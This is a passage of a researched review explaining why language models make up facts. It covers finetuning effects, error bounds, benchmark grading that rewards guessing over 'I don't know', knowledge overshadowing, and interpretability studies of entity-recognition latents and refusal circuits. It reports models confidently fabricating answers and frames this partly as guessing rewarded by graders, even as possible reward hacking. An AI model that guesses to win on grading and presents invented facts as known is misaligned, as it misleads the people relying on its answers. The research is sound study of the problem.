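The closest later test suggests that finetuning also causes fabrication in another way. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned somewhat newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, on an equal mix of facts that the base model knew and facts that it did not. They then asked about other facts that the base model had already known. In their main experiment, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such fall when they trained only on known facts.

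One explanation, close to Kang's, is that a model may learn to answer whether or not it has the facts if every finetuning example rewards an answer. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught models which countries many invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. If a habit of answering were the cause, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy on real places equally. But with a million new facts, the realistic names lowered it by 39 points and the codes by no more than four.

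The damage also rose steadily as the new names more closely resembled those of real cities. In tests with 10,000 new facts, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of code, and measured how similar the base model's internal vectors for the names were to its vectors for real cities.

| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
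| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results don't refute Kang and colleagues, who studied questions that the model could never answer. But a finetuned model may give a wrong answer because finetuning damaged its knowledge of a fact, rather than because it never learned the fact. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model may also place Milan there.

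Kaplan and colleagues explain the damage with a simple model of memory, in which every stored name adds to the score of its own answer. The size of the contribution depends on how much the stored name's vector overlaps with that of the name in the question. Simplified so that different answers do not affect each other, it is

score of answer y for name x = sum of overlap(x, x′) over all stored names x′ whose answer is y

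They use this to explain forgetting, but it would also produce a guess for a name the model has never stored. If a new place name overlapped by 0.7 with ten Italian cities and four Greek ones, Italy would score 7 and Greece 2.8. If the name resembled all the stored names equally, each answer's score would be proportional to the number of names with that answer, so the model would guess much as if it knew nothing about the new name. If the new name closely resembled one stored name, the model would answer with that name's facts. This might explain the confident errors in the synthetic biographies, though nobody has tested it there.

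### Why rare facts force errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof turns text generation into a yes-or-no problem. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones, and call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts statements badly in this way, it must also generate false ones:

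err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The left side is how often the model generates an error, and err_iiv is how often it misjudges whether a statement is valid ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between the share of the model's generated text that is above the threshold and the share of its training text that is. Ordinary training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

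A good model can distinguish correct spellings from incorrect ones with few mistakes because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot distinguish a person's true birthday from the 364 false dates unless that birthday was in its training data.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a huge body of text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts correction terms, which matter when there is little data. For a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million.

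The theorem gives a minimum error rate for a base model but little information about what the errors look like. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, which is reasonable for birthdays but less so for professions. In the earlier example, a guess of "footballer" would be right 40% of the time. When one answer is common, guessing it blindly produces fewer errors, but those errors are more alike.

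*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version of the framework largely removes this problem by allowing any set of plausible statements to count as errors.

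Errors are unavoidable only for a well-calibrated base model. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

### How grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach models to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such grading, even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. Kang's reinforcement learning experiment shows the same incentive on a small scale, since its model guessed when abstaining was penalized as much as an error.

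The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t), then an answer with probability p of being right scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For instance, with a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

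In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues present this argument with new examples and a test. They asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose name does not fit the letters. One real answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

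Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers. For the penalty of zero, they changed the safeguard to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

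This shows that grading changes which methods look worthwhile, but not how much of today's fabrication comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them experimentally. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response differs.

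### When the stock answer beats a known fact

A model can also give a stock answer when its training text contained the right one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the idea that common knowledge can crowd out rarer knowledge. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" outweighs "singer", and the model answers as if asked for a famous North Korean.

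They trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, so that they could control how often each association appeared. Each common sequence shared most of its tokens with a rarer one that had a different ending. They then measured how often the model gave the common ending to the rare sequence, relative to how often it gave it correctly. This rate, R, rose with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

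R = α log(P ÷ P_c)

where α and P_c are constants. Going from 2:1 to 4:1 thus adds as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with how much of the sequence the two had in common. A rate cannot rise forever, so the law can only hold over a limited range.

The mechanism resembles the one behind the blind guess. In both cases, the distinctive part of the prompt has too little effect, so the answer depends on the rest of the prompt. But an unfamiliar name has no effect because the model has no facts to attach to it, whereas "singer" has too little effect even though the word is familiar.

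In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which scientist was meant. An example is a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity, with Einstein and Enrico Fermi as the options. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked only about the deciding fact.

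Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem in which the more common association determines the answer. It assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the odds between the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the experiment is better evidence. The experiment allowed only two answers, neither invented, so it provides little evidence about made-up biographies. It does show that a wrong stock answer doesn't prove the model lacks the fact.

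### Whether the model registers that it is guessing

The blind guess explains why invented biographies have the usual slots and why common values turn up in them, but it does not establish whether anything inside the model marks the answer as a guess. The probabilities alone cannot show this either. A model asked how a fair coin landed should give heads and tails 50% each, even if it knows everything about coins. Similarly, a model might spread its probability over footballer, politician and musician, and produce the same biography, either because it detected an unfamiliar name and switched to a default or because it found nothing useful in the name and continued from the rest of the prompt.

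In Kang's TriviaQA experiment, the model that learned to say "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions also said it on new unfamiliar questions, so its internal activity must have differed between questions it could answer and questions it could not. The model that made up answers started from the same base network, so it may well have had the same information. That information could be a dedicated signal for unfamiliar names, or just the weakness of every answer the model could recall. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the model's internal activity.

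## How a model tells a known name from an unknown one

Once a language model has processed the last token of a name, its internal activity differs depending on whether it has facts about that name. Ferrando and colleagues reported this in November 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The latents that mark known and unknown names in Gemma 2 do so for basketball players, films, cities and songs.

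The position of the signal helps show whether a model detects an unfamiliar name or merely fails to find a strong answer. Models process text from left to right, so the vector at a token cannot depend on later words. In "The song Yellow Submarine appears on the album", the vector at "Submarine" forms before the model has read which fact the prompt asks for. A signal at that token therefore cannot come from a failure to find a strong candidate for the album's title. It could still reflect how little the model has recalled about the song in general.

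### Sorting names by what the model can recall

To look for such a signal, Ferrando and colleagues needed names they could label as known or unknown to a particular model. They took 34,734 names from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and several facts about each.

| Type | Names | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
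| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year of publication, genre |

They had the model complete a sentence about each fact and compared its answers with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got none right. They discarded names with only one right answer.

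This rule guards against lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows nothing about a song, but guesses the genre correctly 30% of the time and the year 5% of the time, and never gets the artist or album right. It gets at least one fact right with probability 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%, so a one-fact rule would count about a third of such songs as known. It gets both the genre and the year right only 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the time.

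Some lucky guesses will still count as knowledge. A city's name can reveal its country, which also narrows down its coordinates. The test checks six facts about each film but only three about each player, so a model has more chances to guess two correctly for a film. Because the test covers only a few facts, it can also label something the model knows as unknown. For example, a model might know a song's lyrics but not its artist, album, year or genre. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they wanted a reasonable split rather than a perfect one.

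### Finding the latents

They next recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and rewrote it with Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders that covers every layer of Gemma 2. For each latent, they calculated f_known, the share of known names on which it was active, and f_unknown, the share of unknown names. The difference is the latent's *separation score*:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

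s_unknown = f_unknown − f_known

For example, a latent that is active on 460 of 500 known names and 35 of 500 unknown ones has an s_known of 0.92 − 0.07 = 0.85. A perfect detector of known names would score 1, and a latent that is active equally often in both groups would score 0.

In the same example, if a tenth of the "unknown" names were really known, the latent would be active on 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 15.5% of that group, and its score would drop to about 0.77. Random labelling errors therefore make the separation look smaller than it is. Errors that follow a pattern are more worrying, because if names that reveal facts tend to be labelled as known, a latent for informative names would also score well. Because Ferrando and colleagues discarded the borderline names, the scores probably overstate how well a latent would separate names in ordinary use.

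A latent can also score well for reasons that have nothing to do with recognition in general. One that is active on famous athletes would separate known players from unknown ones but be useless for songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked the latents by their worst score across the four types. With invented scores for two latents, the choice looks like this:

| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Worst |
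|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Latent A has the better average, but B wins because it works for every type.

The ranking uses only names, so a latent that is active on any rare word might look like a detector of unknown names. To exclude such latents, the researchers dropped any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

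In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The worst-case scores also rose towards the middle layers. The latents in early layers were more specialised, so the model seems to build a general signal from narrower ones.

The selected latents respond to small changes in a name. The known-entity latent activates on Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent activates on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both submarine titles end in the same word, so the signal must depend on more than the last word. The researchers also tested the latents on sentences about companies, artworks and fantasy places, and concluded that they generalise well beyond the four types.

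### Testing the latents on new songs and ordinary text

Songs released after a model's training data ends should be unknown to it, so Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024. They repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, where they had found similar latents.

| Model | Unknown-entity latent active | Known-entity latent active |
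|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but the latents are far from perfect detectors. At least 41% of the new songs activated neither latent in Gemma 2 2B. Some of these may not be mistakes, because new songs often reuse old titles and common phrases. The researchers note that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

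The latents might also track how predictable a token is. In a sentence about the Beatles, "Submarine" is easier to predict after "Yellow" than after "Turquoise". To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared the latents' activity with the probability the model gave each token in a large sample of web text. The correlations ranged from about zero to 0.067, which they call negligible.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a latent that is off on more than 99% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything. The known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B, for example, is on for 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, and the tokens where it is on were a full standard deviation more predictable than average, the correlation would be only about 0.08. A direct comparison is more informative, and it shows that tokens that activate the unknown-entity latents tend to be less predictable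 than others, though Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as modest. Predictability therefore seems to explain at most part of the signal. A later section takes up the separate objection that the latents respond to strange-looking names rather than missing facts.

The basic finding also holds in newer models. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) used probes instead of sparse autoencoders to study 12 chat models from four families: Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and the Polish-adapted Bielik and PLLuM. The names were those of 1,440 Polish entities, from obscure to famous, plus fabricated ones. The probes separated real names from fabricated ones in every family.

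The scores also clearly rose with an entity's popularity on Wikipedia, but only in the Polish-adapted models. The rank correlation averaged between 0.28 and 0.57 in those models and was at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. A model may need training on a lot of text about a subject area before its internal activity reflects degrees of fame. In two of the families, Brzezinka also replaced the Polish question around each name with an English one. The probes separated the names almost as well as before, so they probably did not depend on the question's wording.

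### How a model could compute recognition

Part of how the model produces a latent may lie in its *neurons*. Each layer contains thousands of neurons in addition to its attention heads. A neuron uses its own weights to compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. This sum determines the neuron's activation, which sets how much of a fixed vector it adds back to the stream.

The most detailed proposal concerns GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is simple enough to analyse in detail. *localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared five familiar pairs of tokens, such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", with five unfamiliar ones, such as "Hot cat" and "Shark car". The author searched for neurons that were active on all the familiar pairs and almost inactive on all the unfamiliar ones. Neuron 2946, in the first layer, met both conditions.

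Much of this neuron's input comes from a single attention head, head 7, which looks only at nearby tokens. At the end of a familiar pair, the head puts almost all its attention on the token just before. At the end of an unfamiliar pair, it spreads its attention over about five tokens. The post proposes that the neuron combines three checks:

1. The second token often ends familiar pairs, as "Bush" does.
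2. The two tokens match, so head 7 concentrates on the first one.
3. The first token often begins familiar pairs, as "George" does.

The head's contribution to the neuron is an average over the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention. Tokens that often begin familiar pairs contribute positively, and filler words such as "the" contribute negatively. Suppose "George" contributes +2 and each filler word contributes −1. If the head puts 95% of its attention on "George" and the rest on filler, its contribution is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85. If it puts only 30% on "George", the contribution is 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.10. The neuron therefore switches on only when the head concentrates its attention on a token such as "George".

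*enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, an earlier version of the same post, describes how the author tested the proposal by using it to list pairs that GPT-2 should recognise. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which make about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Requiring strong attention from head 7 left about a million, and requiring a high input to the neuron reduced the number further. The remaining pairs included "Harry Potter", "Hong Kong" and "Homeland Security", but also "Marshall Kong" and "Quant Lynch". The author's impression was that at least half were real.

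A famous surname would match about five first names, including wrong ones. According to the author, the head cannot store each pair separately because it has to compress a huge table of possible pairs into a small matrix. A wrong first name then passes because it appears in many other familiar names. If larger models make similar errors, that might help explain why the models in *HalluLens* so often accepted invented species names made from parts of real ones.

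This is a sketch of one mechanism in one old model. The same person wrote both versions of the post, the test set had ten pairs, and nobody measured the neuron's error rate. The "known" pairs also included ordinary phrases such as "real estate", so the neuron responds to familiar word combinations, whether or not they are names the model has facts about.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for something more specific: a single neuron for each famous entity. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They took 200 popular entities and gave seven models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, they measured how far its activation at the end of the name exceeded its usual level, in standard deviations (z), and then calculated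 a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² ÷ (standard deviation of z)

The formula gives higher scores to neurons that are strongly active across different questions about the same entity. A neuron with z values of 9, 10 and 11 across three prompts scores about 122, while one with 2, 10 and 18 scores about 15. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the highest-scoring neuron was in one of the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

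Yona and colleagues then multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, which cut a measure of the model's recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. The researchers also replaced names with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and switched on the missing entity's neuron. For 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, this put the right answer among the five most likely next tokens 63% of the time. Switching on another entity's neuron did so only 2% of the time.

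The Obama neuron stayed the same for most misspellings, and the one for Paris responded to its name in several languages. But some entities share a neuron in the published list: Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so some of these neurons may track a word as much as an entity. When the researchers switched on an entity's neuron, they chose the strength that worked best for that entity, so the 63% is somewhat optimistic. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other model families.

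If famous entities do have their own neurons, a general recognition signal would be fairly easy to build. Later layers would only have to detect whether any of these neurons was active, since an invented name would activate none. This would fit the finding that latents become more general towards the middle layers, though Yona and colleagues did not test the idea. It would also explain why a name can look familiar to a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question about it.

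### Whether single neurons are the right place to look

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Several studies from 2026 challenge that view. If they are right, researchers may be able to trace name recognition directly through a model's own parts, without training a second network to interpret them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, which made the circuit about as compact as one built from latents. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers measured the combined output of a layer's neurons. Measuring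 each neuron's activation instead was enough to make the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

They also traced how the chat version of the model recalls a fact in two steps, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons for the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, including groups for Dallas, Texas and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Suppressing a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

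*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

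They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The single Obama neuron may not contradict this, because it appears to help identify the person, and losing it could cut off many facts that the model stores elsewhere. The models also differ, and the effects that Yona and colleagues found were strongest in Qwen2.5.

The interpretability company Goodfire has made the broadest claims about how interpretable neurons are. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons directly. Its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In one test, keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons in the relevant parts of a Qwen model raised the model's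 prediction loss by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models and got a less encouraging result. With the same limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons that a Gemma 3 model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed for each token was about 20 times as high. Neurons could each be easy to describe and still be too numerous for anyone to follow by hand.

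None of these five works was designed to explain how models recognise names. They make a search for recognition neurons in current models more promising, but the only published circuit of that kind is still the sketch for GPT-2.

### What the signal changes when the model recalls a fact

Recognition would matter little if the rest of the model ignored it. To see whether it affects recall, Ferrando and colleagues first located the components that retrieve facts, using *activation patching*. This means copying a piece of internal activity from one run of the model into another. Suppose one prompt asks for the team of a known player, and the model prefers "Lakers" to "Warriors". A second prompt asks the same about an unknown player, and the model prefers "Warriors". The researchers copy one vector from the first run to the same place in the second, let the model finish, and calculate

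share recovered = (Lakers score − Warriors score, after patching) ÷ (Lakers score − Warriors score, known player)

The scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. If the gap is 6 points for the known player and 4.5 after patching, the copied vector has restored 75% of the gap. A high percentage means the vector carried much of the information that determines the answer.

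This is how the researchers traced the route described earlier, in which early heads assemble the name and later heads extract its attributes. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these later heads were important for all four types of entity: head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3). Both come well after the recognition signal peaks. The researchers listed some of the words that each head made more likely.

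| Name | L18H5 | L20H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kawhi Leonard, a basketball player | Clippers, Niagara, Raptors | NBA, basketball, Clippers |
| Detmold, a German city | Westfalen, Lancaster, Volkswagen | Germans, Germany, Westfalen |
| "Boombastic", a reggae song | Jamaican, Reggae, Caribbean | reggae, Jamaican, music, song |

The lists mix specific facts, such as Leonard's teams, with general words like "basketball" and "song" that would suit thousands of other names. They also contain noise, such as Niagara and Lancaster, which have no obvious connection to the names beside them.

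Both heads attended much more to the last token of a known name than to the last token of an unknown one. A head divides its attention by giving each earlier token a score and converting the scores to shares. If the name scores 3 and the only other token scores 1, the name gets e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹) = 88% of the attention. If the name's score drops to 1, its share falls to 50%. The score depends partly on the vector at the name, so adding a latent there could change how much of the name's information the head passes on.

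Ferrando and colleagues confirmed this by steering the models. Adding the unknown-entity latent at the last token of known names reduced attention to those names, and adding the known-entity latent to unknown names increased attention to them. They then compared each model's top latents with ten random ones on 100 prompts, measuring average attention across the later heads. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons found a significantly larger effect for the entity latent in the expected direction.

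| Model | Known-entity latent raised attention | Unknown-entity latent lowered attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is Gemma 2 9B, whose top unknown-entity latent barely reduced attention, while the second-ranked one reduced it in nine of ten comparisons. The latent that best separates known names from unknown ones is therefore not always the one that most affects recall, and a model may use several latents for the same purpose.

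These results suggest how an unfamiliar name could lead to a stock answer. If the extraction heads take little information from the name, the model has to make a blind guess from the rest of the prompt, which gives only the type of entity and the kind of fact. The steering tests measured attention, not the content of the answers, so the link to stock answers is an inference. Extra attention to an unknown name cannot supply missing facts, because the heads can only pass on what the vector at the name contains.

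L18H5 and L20H3 are also unlikely to be the whole mechanism. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how widely each head in the Polish-adapted Bielik models spreads its attention, which also separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and ranked the heads separately for four subject areas. Only one or two heads made the top 20 in all four, and the rankings for different areas correlated only moderately (0.27 to 0.56). In those models, at least, the signal is spread over many heads, and the sets of heads for different subject areas only partly overlap.

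## How the recognition signal decides between answering and declining

The same model can make up a fact about an unfamiliar person in one setting and decline to answer in another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) showed this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They first ran it like a base model, on plain text without user or assistant labels. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered pickleball and described it as a paddle sport with elements of tennis, badminton and table tennis. When they asked it as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

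The first answer is a blind guess. In the second case, something about the prompt's format must have overridden the guess, because the model's weights were the same.

### Declining as the default

Lindsey and colleagues looked for the cause with *attribution graphs*. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features (which play the same role as SAE latents) that were active on one prompt, with arrows showing how strongly each feature raised or lowered the others and the answer. Researchers compute the graph on a more readable stand-in for the model, so they still have to test any resulting hypotheses on the model itself.

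The graph for the first word of the apology suggested the following steps:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation with an assistant switch on a group of "can't answer" features. These are normally active when the assistant questions a premise or admits that it lacks information.
2. The pieces of the name "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, switch on "unknown name" features. These strengthen the "can't answer" group.
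3. If the name is familiar, features for that particular person switch on "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group.

Meanwhile, features related to sport push the model to name a sport. The third step does not happen for Batkin, so the push to decline outweighs the push to answer. It does happen for Michael Jordan, and the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive on the Jordan question.

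The first step in this circuit is surprising because the model declines by default and answers only if something shows that the name is familiar. Anthropic called this default counter-intuitive in a plain-language summary of the work. A more natural guess would be that a chat model answers unless something signals that the name is unfamiliar. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, so the model may decline simply because it fails to recognise a name, without needing a separate way to detect unfamiliar ones.

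### Changing the features

If the circuit works this way, activating the "known answer" features should make the model stop declining. When Lindsey and colleagues did this on the Batkin question, the model named sports that seemed random, including chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

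These changed answers are the best evidence for the circuit. The researchers also checked whether changing one group of features affected the others as the graph predicted. Their technique, however, guaranteed that the effects in the earlier layers would match the graph, because it holds the features there at fixed values.

Unexpectedly, switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The evidence for a known answer may be strong enough to outweigh them, or the graph may have left out part of the mechanism. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because they generally had to change features by much more than their original activations to get interesting effects.

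Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot show whether recognition changes how much attention goes to a name, the effect Ferrando and colleagues measured in Gemma 2. Both effects could occur in the same model, with recognition helping it recall the facts and also stopping it from declining.

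### A familiar name without the answer

The circuit also suggests how a model that usually declines can still make things up. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

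For Batson, the model's activity resembled the Batkin case. Two features for unknown names were active, and none of the "known answer" features were. Switching on the "known answer" features caused the model to make something up about Batson too, and the effect grew as their strength increased.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" group. When the researchers substantially inhibited these features, the "can't answer" group recovered and the model eventually declined. It seems that the model recognised the name and that this was enough for it to answer, even though it had no paper to associate with the name.

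To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose the model declines if its total push to decline is above 4. Every conversation with an assistant adds 6 to that total, an unfamiliar name adds up to 3, and recognition subtracts up to 8.

| Name | Assistant | Unfamiliar name | Recognition | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 6 | +3 | 0 | 9 | Declines |
| Josh Batson | 6 | +2 | 0 | 8 | Declines |
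| Andrej Karpathy | 6 | 0 | −3 | 3 | Answers wrongly |
| Michael Jordan | 6 | 0 | −8 | −2 | Answers correctly |

The sum does not depend on whether the model can recall the fact. The model answers the question about Karpathy because his name is familiar enough.

The made-up answer about Karpathy also differs from the one about Batkin. The model had no information about Batkin to make one sport more plausible than another, but it had enough about Karpathy to choose a paper on deep learning. Partial information about a person may therefore be riskier than none, since the model is more likely to answer and the answer is more believable. These are only a few hand-picked examples, though, and the researchers do not report how often the circuit fails in this way.

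### Making Gemma 2 decline

A few months earlier, Ferrando and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They tested whether the latents that separate known names from unknown ones change how often Gemma 2's chat version declines to answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown players, films, cities and songs, and counted the answers that contained stock refusal phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

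The unmodified 2B model declined some of these questions. It declined almost all of them when the researchers added the unknown-entity latent to the residual stream, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. The same change made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player the model had previously declined to discuss.

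They also tried the opposite of adding a latent, by making the model unable to produce it. This is called *weight orthogonalisation*. Every part of the model that writes to the residual stream does so through a matrix of weights, and the researchers removed from each row **w** of these matrices the part that points along the latent's direction **d**:

**w** → **w** − (**w** · **d**)**d**

If **d** is (0, 0, 1) and a row is (2, 3, 4), the new row is (2, 3, 0). After this edit, no layer can write along **d**. The modified model declined far fewer questions about unknown names. This supports the circuit in a way that steering cannot, because it does not require pushing the latent to an unusually high value. But the edit changes the model at every token and layer, and it also affects anything else that uses the same direction.

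The effects were weaker in larger models, though Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown names, so the researchers also tested it on known ones. Adding the model's unknown-entity latent made it decline more often, and removing that latent's direction made it decline less often. Adding the known-entity latent, however, did not reduce refusals.

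The latents also influenced Gemma 2 2B's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about. Adding the unknown-entity latent to familiar names weakened the preference for "yes", and adding the known-entity latent to unfamiliar names slightly strengthened it. The signal therefore affects more than stock refusal phrases, although the model used it poorly when asked directly.

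The strength at which the researchers added a latent greatly affected the model's answers. They published Gemma 2 2B's answers at a range of strengths for one question, which asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. The model has no facts about him.

| Strength added | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | No access to personal details such as birthplaces |
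| 400 | No information found about a player of that name |
| 500 | A professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details of his birthplace |
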